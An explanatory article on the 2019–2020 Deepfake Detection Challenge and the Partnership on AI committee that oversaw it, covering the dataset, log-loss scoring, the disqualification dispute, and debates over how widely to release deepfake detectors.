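# The Partnership on AI's AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

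## What was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and who sat on the committee that oversaw it?

The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) was a public contest to build software that recognises videos altered with machine learning. Facebook announced it in September 2019 and supplied most of the money. Teams competed from December 2019 to March 2020, and Facebook named the winners that June. A new body oversaw the contest: the AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, news organisations and civil society groups. In March 2020 the Partnership published a report on the committee's work, which argued that detection software could not deal with manipulated media on its own. (A 2026 contest of the same name, which Biometric Update, in *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new Deepfake Detection Challenge*, describes,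 belongs to the UK Home Office and is unrelated.)

### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and detectors

In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Facebook researchers Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) used the word "deepfake" only for videos containing a face swap produced by a deep neural network. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers.) Others, such as Paris and Donovan in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, use the word more broadly for any video in which machine learning has blended or generated human faces and bodies.

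Most of the fakes in the contest were made with one technique, the autoencoder. It uses an encoder to compress a picture of a face into a short numerical description and a decoder to rebuild the face from that description. To swap two people's faces, the forger trains a single encoder on both faces but a separate decoder for each person. The shared encoder learns what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learns one person's features. The forger then runs a frame of the first person through the encoder and the second person's decoder. This produces the second person's face in the first person's pose, which other software blends into the original frame. According to Dolhansky and colleagues, training for one pair of people takes about a day on a single graphics processor, and a consumer model is good enough.

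A cheapfake needs none of this. Paris and Donovan coined the term (they write "cheap fake") for manipulation with cheap software or no software at all, such as slowing or speeding up a clip, hiring a lookalike, or passing off footage of one event as another. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) gives the example of a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, in which she seemed drunk because someone had slowed the recording. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, prefers the word "shallowfake" and also applies it to unaltered videos that people share with a false description. The contest dealt only with deepfakes, and a program that looks for traces of a face swap would find none in a genuine clip with a false caption.

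A detector is a model trained to estimate the probability that a piece of media is fake. Its developers train it on many clips labelled real or fake, adjusting it until its outputs fit the labels. Many detectors work on still frames. In the contest's first baseline tests, described in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019) sampled one frame per second and set two thresholds, one for the probability at which a frame counted as suspicious and one for how many suspicious frames it took to classify the whole video as fake.

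The contest ranked detectors by log loss, which is the average penalty over all clips, so lower is better. The penalty for each clip is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores about 0.69. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If a detector gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01, the penalty for that clip is about 4.6.

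### Why Facebook wanted a new dataset

In its announcement, Facebook (2019) argued that shared datasets and common tests had sped up other branches of AI, citing ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. For deepfakes, it wrote, "the industry doesn't have a great dataset or benchmark". These were needed partly because forensic experts can examine a single important video, but not the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day.

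The existing datasets support the complaint. The version of Celeb-DF that Dolhansky and colleagues listed in October 2019 had 1,203 videos, and FaceForensics++ had 5,000. Both used YouTube videos without the consent of the people shown. Google released a dataset with paid actors that September, but it had only 28 of them. Having so few faces is a technical problem as well as an ethical one, because a detector can learn to recognise the people in its training data instead of the signs of forgery.

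Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who agreed to let its researchers manipulate their faces. The final dataset used 960 of them and contained 128,154 clips, of which 104,500 were fake. Dolhansky and colleagues estimated that training face-swapping models on every possible pair in one group of 857 people would take almost 1,000 years of processor time, so they matched people who looked alike and trained models on 6,683 pairs, which took 18 years of processor time.

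Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, told reporters that deepfakes were not yet a serious problem on the site, according to Fortune (2019). Facebook also already had its own detector. Engadget reported after the results came out that Schroepfer saw the contest as a way to give the whole industry a basic starting point, and that he wanted to prepare early because slowness had hurt the company before.

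### Timeline, sponsors and money

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2019 | Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and academics from six universities announce the contest; the Partnership announces the Steering Committee |
| 21 October 2019 | Facebook releases about 5,000 preview videos to researchers; Amazon joins |
| 11 December 2019 | The contest opens, with the full training set, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference |
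| 12 March 2020 | The Partnership on AI publishes its report |
| 31 March 2020 | Entries close: 2,114 participants have submitted 35,109 models |
| April–May 2020 | The organisers test the entries on unseen clips |
| 12 June 2020 | Facebook names the winners |

*A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Leibowicz, 2020) announced the report's publication in March, nineteen days before entries closed, so the Partnership and the committee wrote their recommendations without knowing how well any detector would do on the final test.

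Facebook committed more than $10 million for the dataset, research grants and prizes. The prizes totaled $1 million, which Neurohive's *Facebook AI Launches The Large Deepfake Detection Challenge* lists as $500,000, $300,000, $100,000, $60,000 and $40,000 for the first five places. Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services, said it contributed up to $1 million in credits, which researchers could spend on its computers over two years.

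Kaggle, a data science contest website owned by Google (VentureBeat, 2019), hosted the challenge. Entrants trained their detectors on Facebook's videos and submitted code, which then ran on two sets of clips they could not see. A public test set of 4,000 clips determined the leaderboard during the contest. A separate black-box test set of 10,000 clips, half made for the challenge and half found on the internet, decided the winners. The best model classified about 65 per cent of those correctly. Entrants could compete without sharing their models, but according to Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019), winners had to publish their work as open source to receive the prize money.

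### Where the committee came from

A group of technology companies that included Amazon and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Its partners had been discussing synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered, for about a year before Facebook's contest appeared, and WITNESS had started even earlier. On 11 June 2018, WITNESS and First Draft, a project on misinformation then based at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, held an expert meeting on the subject (WITNESS, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media + Deepfakes*, 2018). By that November, Sam Gregory, program director of WITNESS, was co-chairing the Partnership's group on AI's social and societal influence with Facebook, according to WITNESS (2019).

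That group led to a workshop that the Partnership, the BBC and WITNESS hosted in London at the end of May 2019. WITNESS calls it the "media preparedness" meeting. *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (Leibowicz, Ellis and Gregory, 2019) lists the workshop's four subjects as detection, authentication and provenance (records of where a piece of media came from and how it has changed), coordination between organisations, and ways of warning the public. The participants were already asking how smaller newsrooms, including those in the Global South, could get access to detectors. Although the workshop was supposed to be about AI, they kept returning to manipulation that doesn't need it.

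Eight of the committee's nine eventual members took part, with Amazon the only exception. Other participants, such as Twitter and Agence France-Presse, did not become members.

Lyons (2019) announced the committee in *The Partnership on AI Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity* on 5 September, the same day as the contest. The committee was to be a standing body with several projects, starting with oversight of the contest. The Partnership on AI said the committee and associated organisations would be "independently overseeing the Challenge", including its governance and scoring, but the committee's role turned out to be narrower than that phrase suggests.

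### The nine members

*On AI & Media Integrity* (Leibowicz, 2019), published the day the Deepfake Detection Challenge opened, lists all the members of the committee that oversaw it: Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, The New York Times, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, XPRIZE, First Draft and WITNESS.

The three companies also sponsored or organised the contest. Microsoft helped to announce it. Amazon joined six weeks later, and Facebook (2019) described it as a technical partner in its October update. Besides the credits, Amazon offered help from its machine learning staff and a place in its online marketplace for entrants' finished models.

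Three members were news organisations: the British public broadcaster BBC, the Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, and the American daily newspaper The New York Times. The two broadcasters were interested in much more than detectors. In the summer of 2019 the BBC convened a summit on disinformation that produced the Trusted News Charter, and Cartt.ca's *CBC/Radio-Canada joins global media fight against disinformation* reports that the Canadian broadcaster signed up to it. Signatories promised to work together on confirming the sources of material and on media education. A newsroom must avoid broadcasting fakes, but it must also convince audiences that its own footage is real, and a deepfake detector does little to help with that.

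The remaining three came from outside both industries. XPRIZE runs prize competitions to encourage solutions to large social problems. When it announced that it was joining, it called the DFDC the first of many AI projects on misinformation and data provenance that it planned to support. First Draft, by then a nonprofit working against disinformation, was concerned with what happens after detection. It set up a research fellowship with the Partnership on how to tell the public that a video has been manipulated, and noted in the announcement that many manipulation techniques don't involve AI.

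WITNESS set out its position in the most detail. When it joined in September 2019, it published *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs*, which names three things it would press for in judging any detection method.

WITNESS's first concern was accessibility, meaning how many people could get and use a detector, particularly outside the United States and Europe. Its evidence came from meetings with journalists, fact-checkers and activists, including a national meeting in Brazil. WITNESS (2020) later reported that participants there complained that they still had no easy way to check whether a video circulating on WhatsApp was just an old one with a new description, and that deepfake detection was "a luxury" until they did.

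The next issue was explainability. A journalist who calls a video fake has to persuade a sceptical audience, and a bare probability from a program nobody can inspect is weak support. WITNESS expected this problem to be worst where people already distrusted both the media and automated decisions.

The third priority was relevance to real cases. Fact-checkers often work under time pressure on videos that are only partly fake and that have lost quality through compression and repeated sharing across social networks. WITNESS doubted the value of methods that worked only on cleaner material. This priority directly concerned the choice of videos for the contest, the one part the committee had no chance to influence.

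### The missing universities

The Partnership on AI said in its founding post that academic institutions would sit on the committee alongside companies, media and civil society, and Facebook repeated this in September and October. But Leibowicz's December list includes no university. The nonprofit Meedan joined some years later, and the existing members it named did not include a university either.

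The academics involved in the contest advised Facebook. Researchers from Cornell Tech, MIT, Oxford, Berkeley, Maryland and the University at Albany were involved when it was announced. In October, Pietro Perona of Caltech, who also held a fellowship from Amazon Web Services, joined as technical adviser, and Laura Leal-Taixé of the Technical University of Munich and Luisa Verdoliva of the University of Naples Federico II joined as academic advisers. Leal-Taixé's role was to help with the dataset. Much of the independent expertise in image forensics therefore went to the company making the videos, and the committee's outside members had to judge technical questions without a university researcher among them.

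### Facebook's several roles

Facebook was the contest's main funder. Its researchers made the training videos and assembled both hidden test sets, and its managers ran the programme. Facebook also entered the contest and sat on the committee that oversaw it. That committee grew out of a group Facebook had co-chaired.

There were good reasons for some of this overlap. No other member had offered to pay for thousands of actors and years of processor time, and a committee without Facebook would have had to govern the contest at a distance from the people building it. Six of the nine members were not technology companies. Still, calling the oversight "independent" is generous, because the main funder had a seat on the committee and the other two technology companies were partners in the same project.

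Facebook's own entry in the challenge was the most awkward of its roles. Its researchers, Dolhansky and colleagues, chose not to propose a detector in their paper, reasoning that people who make a dataset know how its fakes were produced and may favour methods that suit it. Facebook made itself ineligible for prize money, which removed the financial motive but would not have removed any advantage in the rankings. In the end, according to Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the team's final model ran into run-time problems on the black-box test set and did not appear on the final leaderboard.

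## What could the committee decide, and what was outside its control?

When the Partnership on AI announced the committee, it described a larger role than any later account does. It promised that the committee's independent oversight would extend to "determining competition governance and scoring participants". Read literally, this meant the committee would both make the rules and judge the entrants. On the same day, Facebook wrote only that the committee would facilitate and oversee the contest's governance.

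By the time the contest opened in December, the claim had become more modest. Leibowicz, who led this work at the Partnership, wrote that the committee had guided governance and helped shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and access to the finished models. The members had weighed how journalists and fact-checkers might get the models against the risk that forgers would use them to practise evading detection.

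WITNESS (2020) gave a similar list from a member's point of view. It included the scoring and judging criteria and the terms for sharing entries, and added the allocation of money within the challenge fund. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) wrote in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that nine experts had "weighed in on the challenge's governance", which describes advice.

None of these accounts mentions a vote, a veto or an occasion when the committee overruled Facebook. The members may have changed the organisers' minds in meetings, but nothing published shows that they could require the organisers to do anything.

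Some participants thought this arrangement gave them enough independence to be useful. Leibowicz (2025) interviewed 13 people for *Regulating Reality*, all from organisations that took part in the contest's governance or in a later Partnership project on synthetic media. One of them, from civil society, said the Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy" but that there was "just enough distance". The interviewee reasoned that the Partnership would lose its place if it did too much for industry. Companies help fund the Partnership, while civil society members pay no dues. Leibowicz had worked on the contest herself, and several people declined interviews because of constraints from their employers, so her interviews may well have missed the harshest criticism.

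### A dataset already in production

The clearest limit on the committee was the dataset. According to WITNESS, the committee had no input on how it was built because of when the committee was formed. On 5 September, Facebook was already commissioning the videos while the Partnership was still assembling the members. Yet eight of the nine people who became members had met in London that May to discuss deepfakes, so Facebook and the Partnership already knew months earlier whom to ask.

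By Facebook's account, outsiders may have had slightly more influence. Irina Kofman, who managed the contest at Facebook, said in the company's launch post that "academic advisers and partners" had commented on the 5,000 or so clips released in October, and that Facebook had improved the dataset as a result. She did not name the partners, and some may have sat on the committee. But Facebook had already chosen face swaps using paid actors, and comments on finished clips were unlikely to change that.

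The dataset determined what the contest counted as fake. Dolhansky and colleagues replaced the speaker's voice in some clips, whether or not they had also swapped the face, but did not count a changed voice as a deepfake. A detector that flagged a clip in which only the voice was fake would therefore have lost points, although a fact-checker would want to know that the voice was fake.

The dataset contained no ordinary footage with a false description. WITNESS cited a survey of fact-checks about COVID-19, collected by First Draft, in which 59 per cent of the videos were existing footage that someone had reworked or put in a false context. One was described as showing a market in Wuhan but came from Indonesia. WITNESS had joined the committee to press for relevance to cases like these, but it was left out of the decision it cared about most, which was what went into the dataset.

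Facebook's researchers had the actors filmed in everyday settings without professional lighting, because they had in mind fakes meant to harm a single person who might not be a public figure. They also degraded or altered about 79 per cent of the test clips they made, for example by blurring them, lowering the resolution or laying text and images over the picture. These changes made the clips somewhat more like the compressed, repeatedly shared videos that WITNESS had described, but did not widen the range of deceptions.

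The committee had evidently discussed the gap. On the day Facebook released the full training set, Leibowicz listed questions the committee's work had raised, including how one might "eventually" build a dataset with a realistic mix of harmful deepfakes. In its report, the Partnership drew on the experience to advise organisers to bring in outside groups early enough for them to influence the design of the data, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary.

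### What log loss rewards

The committee had more room to influence scoring, which both the Partnership and WITNESS described as part of its remit. The contest scored detectors by log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily.

For a single fake clip, the penalties look like this:

| Detector's probability that the clip is fake | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
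| 0.01 | 4.605 |

The mistake in the last row adds about 44 times as much to the log loss as the answer in the first row, so the more accurate of two detectors can rank lower. Suppose one detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on nine clips out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. Its log loss is 0.555. Another detector is right on only eight clips, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on those eight and 0.2 on the other two. Its log loss is 0.500, so it ranks higher.

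There is a good case for rewarding caution in this way. Dolhansky and colleagues describe a setting in which experts have already picked out a suspicious video and want a detector's output as one more piece of evidence. They need to know how much weight to give that output, and a detector that often gives wrong answers with high confidence would be worse than having no detector.

### Why a half-fake test set says little about a platform

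A platform that scans every upload faces a different problem, because almost all the videos are real. Half the clips in each of the contest's hidden test sets were fake. Dolhansky and colleagues thought there might in reality be less than one deepfake for every million real videos.

The difference affects precision, the share of flagged videos that are actually fake. The table compares how a hypothetical detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real videos would perform in two settings. The first is a set of 10,000 clips, half of them fake. The second is a platform where 100 videos in a million are fake, a far higher rate than Facebook's researchers expected.

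| | Half-fake test set | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Fake videos | 5,000 | 100 |
| Real videos | 5,000 | 999,900 |
| Fakes caught | 4,500 | 90 |
| Real videos wrongly flagged | 50 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |

Both columns describe the same detector. On the test set, almost every video it flags is fake, but on the platform a moderator would have to review about 112 flagged videos to find one fake. If the platform removed flagged videos automatically, nearly all of the people it penalised would have done nothing wrong. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because the detector classifies 99 per cent of the platform's videos correctly, while a program that labelled every video real would classify 99.99 per cent correctly.

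Facebook's researchers understood the problem before the contest opened. In their October 2019 paper on the preview clips, Dolhansky and colleagues wrote that the contest's metrics needed to capture the effect of false positives, and proposed a measure called weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

Here TP is the number of fakes the detector catches and FP is the number of real videos it wrongly flags. The weight α corrects for the shortage of real videos in the test. If there are *x* real videos for every fake on the platform and *y* for every fake in the test set, α is *x*/*y*. In the example above, *x* is 9,999 and *y* is 1, so each wrongly flagged video counts 9,999 times. Weighted precision is then 4,500 / (4,500 + 9,999 × 50), or 0.9 per cent, the same as the precision on the platform.

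The choice of α greatly affects weighted precision. The preview paper gave about 40 million as a realistic value but reported results with α set to 100, because the preview set had so few real clips that a handful of errors would have changed the figures drastically. Even at 100, one existing detector the researchers tested had a weighted precision of about 12 per cent, compared with an ordinary precision of 93 per cent. It caught only 8 per cent of the fakes.

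Facebook nevertheless ranked the entries by log loss. Dolhansky and colleagues gave two reasons: weighted precision can be extremely small and somewhat noisy, and a contest needs only to rank its entrants, not to measure how they would perform in use. With α at 9,999, for example, a detector that catches 4,500 fakes and makes no false alarms has a weighted precision of 100 per cent. A single false alarm cuts that to 31 per cent and a second to 18 per cent, so one odd clip could have decided who won half a million dollars.

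These are sound reasons for not using weighted precision to award prizes, but they don't explain why half the test set had to be fake. The researchers said, correctly, that a set matching real traffic would need too many videos. They could still have used a larger share of genuine videos. Facebook had 48,190 original videos from its actors, averaging more than a minute each, and genuine clips don't require face-swapping models. Including more genuine clips would have made false alarms easier to measure.

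According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Partnership recommended in the committee's report that scoring rules account for how much rarer generated content is than authentic content, and that they be hard to game. The contest's ranking did not account for this difference. There is no record of whether the committee's members argued for doing so at the time and lost, or reached the view too late. Facebook calculated weighted precision for the entries after the contest, but this did not affect the prizes.

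Explainability and ease of use also did not count toward the ranking, although WITNESS had joined partly to press for them. A detector that no journalist could interpret could still win if its probabilities were good.

### The disqualification of All Faces Are Real

The contest's most public dispute was over All Faces Are Real, a team that finished first in the preliminary standings but was not among the winners Facebook named in June 2020. Facebook said that the top two teams had used outside data that the rules did not allow. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* describes the rule and the team's reply.

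The rules allowed teams to use outside training data if every other participant could use it for the contest free of charge and the team shared access to it on the contest's forum before the entry deadline. The team All Faces Are Real had used the Flickr-Faces-HQ dataset and its own set of face images from YouTube videos. The videos had a CC-BY licence, which allows commercial use.

According to the team, Facebook and Kaggle said it had met those conditions but had broken a separate rule on documenting winning submissions. They asked for additional permissions or licences from the people in the images. The team had none and could not identify those people. The team said Facebook believed some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights" but had not specified which data. It also asked why Kaggle had never explained that outside data had to meet the stricter documentation rule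 too.

Facebook's concern was reasonable, because a CC-BY licence comes from a video's copyright holder and does not show that the people on screen agreed to have their faces used to train software. Facebook had paid thousands of actors to avoid that problem, and it was about to have the winners publish their work.

The team's complaint about fair warning is harder to answer. Selim Seferbekov, who eventually won, had asked on the forum how the organisers would check outside data, and his question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months, according to Synced. Yet Facebook's researchers seem to have had a firm view. Dolhansky and colleagues pasted the logos of YouTube deepfake channels onto genuine test clips to catch models that had learned to associate those logos with fakes. They described overfitting to YouTube data as something the rules did not allow, which entrants deserved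 to hear before the deadline.

Later contests had more explicit rules about outside data. DrivenData's *Meta AI Video Similarity Challenge*, sponsored by Facebook's parent company, required a valid licence for any outside data. DrivenData also warned entrants in a 2023 contest that the top performers would have to certify in writing that they had permission to use all the outside data they had used.

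All Faces Are Real still placed seventh on Facebook's final leaderboard, with a log loss of 0.445315. Each team could enter two submissions in the final evaluation, so this may be the score of its other submission. Seventh place carried no prize, and the rules limited any claim for damages to $10 of out-of-pocket costs.

Facebook announced the decision, and the team described discussions with both Facebook and Kaggle. Bojan Tunguz, a data scientist at NVIDIA, accused Facebook of having "bullied" Kaggle into it, though the tweet that Synced quotes contains no evidence. It is unclear whether Facebook or Kaggle made the final decision.

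No known public record shows the committee taking part in the dispute. Neither Synced nor Facebook mentions the committee in connection with it, and the Partnership's report had come out three months earlier. Yet the committee was supposed to have a say in both entry requirements and judging criteria, and the dispute was between an entrant and the contest's main funder. A committee with the powers described in the founding announcement would have decided the case itself, or at least heard an appeal.

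## What did the 2020 report recommend, and why?

In March 2020, the Partnership on AI published *The Deepfake Detection Challenge: Insights and Recommendations for AI and Media Integrity*. In her announcement, Leibowicz described six insights with recommendations. She called for giving journalists, fact-checkers, policymakers and civil society groups more access to detectors and other means of checking media, while keeping the same tools from people making malicious fakes, two goals that are in tension.

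The Montreal AI Ethics Institute went through the individual recommendations, without numbering them, in a summary twelve days later.

### Why a better detector would not be enough

Fact-checkers want to know whether a video misleads people, as well as whether AI has altered it. The slowed recording of Nancy Pelosi misled viewers without any AI. A genuine clip with a false caption can also mislead, especially when people believe the caption and never watch the whole clip, as the Institute noted. Some AI-generated videos are harmless or informative, so a correct "synthetic" label on a satirical sketch is not a reason for a moderator to remove it.

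Even a detector that works well against malicious deepfakes may stop working well, because forgers change their methods in response. The Partnership therefore wanted newsrooms to use detectors alongside the checks they already made. It recommended that platforms use them to sort uploads when there were too many to check by hand, so that human reviewers could look at the suspicious videos.

Sorting videos for review suits an unreliable detector, because a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't remove a user's genuine video. But deepfakes are so rare that most flagged videos would still be genuine. Reviewers would also never see the fakes the detector missed.

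### Tools that journalists could use

Large platforms can build their own detectors and hire people to interpret the results, but small newsrooms usually can't. The Partnership advised developers to consider these users from the start and make simple tools that fit into their existing work.

According to the Institute, the report also recommended that contests spend part of the prize money on interface design and judge entries on how well they explained their results. One suggestion was to draw boxes around the manipulated regions of a picture. A journalist who sees a box around a blurred jawline can examine the jawline and form an opinion, which a probability of 0.87 alone doesn't allow.

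The DFDC had not rewarded explanation or interface design. There was a practical reason to leave them out, since software can score thousands of probabilities automatically but people have to judge an interface. A separate prize for a few finalists would have avoided most of that judging.

### Better data, repeated contests and more time

The Partnership recommended that datasets include varied settings and resemble the material people encounter. The Institute's summary adds that most existing datasets were aimed at limiting the spread of pornography. A detector trained on them may be of little use to a reporter checking war footage.

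Contests should also be held often, because methods for making fakes can change within months. They should include adversarial testing, in which one team attacks a detector while another defends and repairs it. The DFDC's hidden clips included alterations meant to imitate a forger's tricks, but no attackers adapted the clips to each entry.

After the contest, Facebook arranged for researchers from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich to try to trick the winning models before their release. The researchers showed ways to make the models miss fakes and flag real videos as fake. The work was useful but came too late to affect the ranking. An entrant who had made a detector harder to fool, but with a somewhat worse log loss, would have ranked lower.

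The Partnership also advised the organisers to budget time for early consultation with outside groups, agree on goals and deliverables at the outset, and send reading for everyone to finish before a meeting. It stressed long working relationships in which members could have difficult conversations. The committee had only fourteen weeks between its announcement and the opening of the contest.

### Hybrid release and the open-source rule

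The committee's most specific proposal was to release the winning detectors in stages, an approach known as hybrid release. The winners would immediately publish papers explaining their methods. Trusted organisations would receive a licence to use the software straight away, but could not make it public. The code and trained models would become open to everyone after about six to twelve months.

The delay was meant to let fact-checkers use the detectors for several months before forgers had a copy to practise against. Researchers would still get everything eventually.

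The contest instead required prize winners to open-source their work. Facebook had announced this rule on 11 December 2019, three months before the committee published its advice.

The committee may have made the proposal privately before then. Its members had weighed access to detectors against the risk of evasion by the day Facebook announced the rule, as Leibowicz wrote at the time. The Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, which she wrote with Jonathan Stray and Emily Saltz in July 2020, says that the committee "advocated for a hybrid release model" in its work on the contest, but gives no date. It is therefore unclear whether Facebook rejected the idea or set the rule before hearing it.

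Facebook's December announcement set no deadline for publication, so the rule might have allowed a delay. The licences would have been harder to arrange afterwards, because entrants kept the rights to their trained models and the prize terms were the organisers' best opportunity to require winners to license them to newsrooms. By June, Facebook was helping the winners release their code.

Schroepfer, Facebook's technology chief, gave reporters a reason for openness that month, according to VentureBeat. He said that nine months earlier, nobody could download a good deepfake detector. He thought a working baseline was probably more important at that stage than worrying about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

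Facebook was more cautious with its own systems, and kept the detector it was already using secret to prevent reverse-engineering, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*. Schroepfer also said that Facebook's engineers would borrow ideas from the winner, Selim Seferbekov, but not use his software, partly to keep people from working out how to trick Facebook's detector, as Kahn reported in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* (2020).

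These positions are compatible if the public detector is only for research. But a newsroom without engineers would have only the public detector, which forgers could also study. Hybrid release was an attempt to give such newsrooms something better, at least for a few months.

The proposal also had weaknesses. A capable adversary could rebuild a detector from the published paper, and anyone could attack the original once the delay ended. Someone would also have to decide which organisations to trust.

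### The May 2020 workshop

The Partnership discussed these problems in a series of workshops in May 2020 with about 40 people from journalism, fact-checking, human rights, technology and media forensics. One expert estimated that someone with unlimited access to a detector could in a day build a generator that fooled it. If so, the six to twelve months before open release could be most of a detector's useful life.

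The Partnership on AI suggested giving verified users access through an online service that limited each user to as many requests as a person might reasonably make. Users would get results but not the model itself. The Partnership expected some unauthorised people to get in anyway, and the limit would stop them from using the service to train a generator automatically. The Partnership also offered to act as a neutral clearinghouse that could help decide who got access.

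Participants thought organisations first needed to agree on whom they were defending against. Several companies already had teams attacking their detectors, but there was no consensus on which adversaries were likely, what they would fake or whom they would target. Limits on access that stop a teenager with a phone app may do little against an intelligence agency.

The journalists also described manipulations that a face-swap detector would miss. For example, changing the weather in a video of a troop deployment could mislead viewers about when the troops moved. For cases like that, and for old footage with a new caption, participants wanted a reverse video search to find earlier copies in the platforms' huge collections. They considered a verified copy of the unmodified original the only clearly useful kind of explanation. Heat maps showing suspicious areas might be easier to read than probabilities,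 but nobody had rigorously tested them.

Another proposal was a common software interface, which would let tool builders quickly replace detectors as they became outdated, without making journalists learn a new program. Participants also wanted a shared database of known fakes and more training in media forensics, since some journalists saw detection as a specialist's job. Reuters and Facebook offered an online course in 16 languages, but it did not teach people how to interpret a detector's probabilities.

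### Five levels of exposure

In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), Leibowicz and colleagues named the dilemma that making a detector more accessible also makes it easier to evade. They consulted ten people from media, industry and civil society in three one-hour sessions, and distinguished five levels of detector exposure.

| Level, from most to least exposed | What people outside the developer can get | What can go wrong |
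|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The complete working detector | Any determined adversary can learn to hide the signs it looks for |
| Open access queries | Results for a nearly unlimited number of clips | Adversaries can keep testing altered versions until one passes |
| Public untrained model | A full description, without the trained settings | Well-resourced groups can train their own copy |
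| Controlled access service | Results for approved users, often with a limit on requests | Someone may steal an approved user's login |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even knowledge that it exists | It still performs poorly on kinds of fakes it was not trained on |

Facebook's prize rule put the winning detectors in the first row. Under hybrid release, the detectors would have started with a published description and restricted licences, and moved to the first row later. Giving licensees the model itself is riskier than offering a controlled service, because the developer cannot tell whether the recipient's computers are secure and cannot reliably take the model back.

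A detection service gives its provider more control over access. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a government agency steals a New York Times reporter's password to such a service and uses it to check a planned fake. The provider notices the sudden rise in traffic and locks the account.

If a platform immediately labels every upload that its detector flags, anyone can query the detector by posting a video, so a forger can test whether a fake is caught. Keeping the code secret, as Facebook did, does not prevent this. Leibowicz and colleagues noted that delaying the response gives a forger less information, and that using a detector only to compile overall statistics gives none. But a delay also means that more people see a viral fake without a warning.

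Explaining a verdict creates a similar problem, because identifying the flaw that exposed a fake helps the public believe the verdict but also shows forgers what to fix. The boxes the Partnership had recommended a year earlier would have both effects.

### The thousand-try calculation

Leibowicz and colleagues used an example to show the danger of leaving a detector open to queries. If a detector is 99.9 per cent accurate, meaning it misses one in every thousand altered versions of a fake, a forger who keeps submitting slightly different versions will need 1,000 tries on average to get one through.

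If *q* is the probability that any single version passes, the average number of tries is 1/*q*, and the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 0.001, the forger has a 50 per cent chance of success after 693 tries, about 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 2,995. A program could submit that many quickly. With a limit of ten requests a day, the forger would have about a 1 per cent chance of success each day and would wait 100 days on average. A limit per account works less well if the forger controls many accounts.

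The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next, but versions of the same video rarely are. If small changes leave intact the flaw that the detector picks up, it may catch every version. A forger who learns from each result, however, may need far fewer than 1,000 tries. The figure is best read as an illustration of how little high accuracy helps when a forger can easily make unlimited attempts.

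### Vetted hubs

Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that no single level of detector exposure was best. Sharing a detector too widely lets adversaries defeat it, but sharing too little leaves most defenders without current tools and discourages research. They suggested sharing the strongest detectors among a few trusted developers and offering weaker versions through civil society hubs, with monitoring and limits on requests.

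A hub would vet applicants from its own network, give them access and help pay for it. It would have incentives to admit as many people as possible, but could lose its own access if it vetted them carelessly. Potentially very harmful videos would go to experts with better detectors. The paper named First Draft, a member of the committee, as a possible hub, and proposed specialist forensic services for news organisations that could not afford their own.

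The arrangement would reduce use of the strongest detectors, since each use may reveal something about them. It would work best against people who depend on consumer apps. To make those people easier to catch, the paper also suggested that app stores require synthetic media tools to add hidden signatures to their output. A government with its own researchers could avoid the signatures and perhaps break into a hub.

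### WITNESS's objection

WITNESS welcomed the March 2020 report and saw many of its own concerns in it, but wrote that April that "critical concerns remain about global accessibility". Participants at its meeting in sub-Saharan Africa had worried that advanced detection methods would take a long time to reach grassroots groups, or even news outlets.

The detection dilemma paper conceded much of this. Without enough money for vetting organisations and forensic services, restricted access could protect detectors for wealthier countries while leaving people in poorer ones with little. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledged the counterargument that this might still be better than useless detectors everywhere. They left open who should get access, what kind, and how to decide.

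In early 2021, WITNESS and the Partnership put those questions to focus groups of journalists, activists and fact-checkers from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. WITNESS (2021) reported that many participants leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary but also wanted open tools, particularly for the most vulnerable and poorly funded groups. They also doubted that outsiders would choose the right intermediaries. A country's dominant media company may look like an obvious choice from abroad but have ties to the government or lack the trust of the people who need help.

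A case from Myanmar that year showed the danger of open access to detection tools without support. In a video released in March, a detained politician with a distorted face and voice accused Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's deposed leader, of taking gold and cash. People ran the video through an online detector, which rated it fake with more than 90 per cent certainty, but WITNESS thought it probably wasn't a deepfake. The people using the detector didn't know when such tools fail and had no expert to ask.

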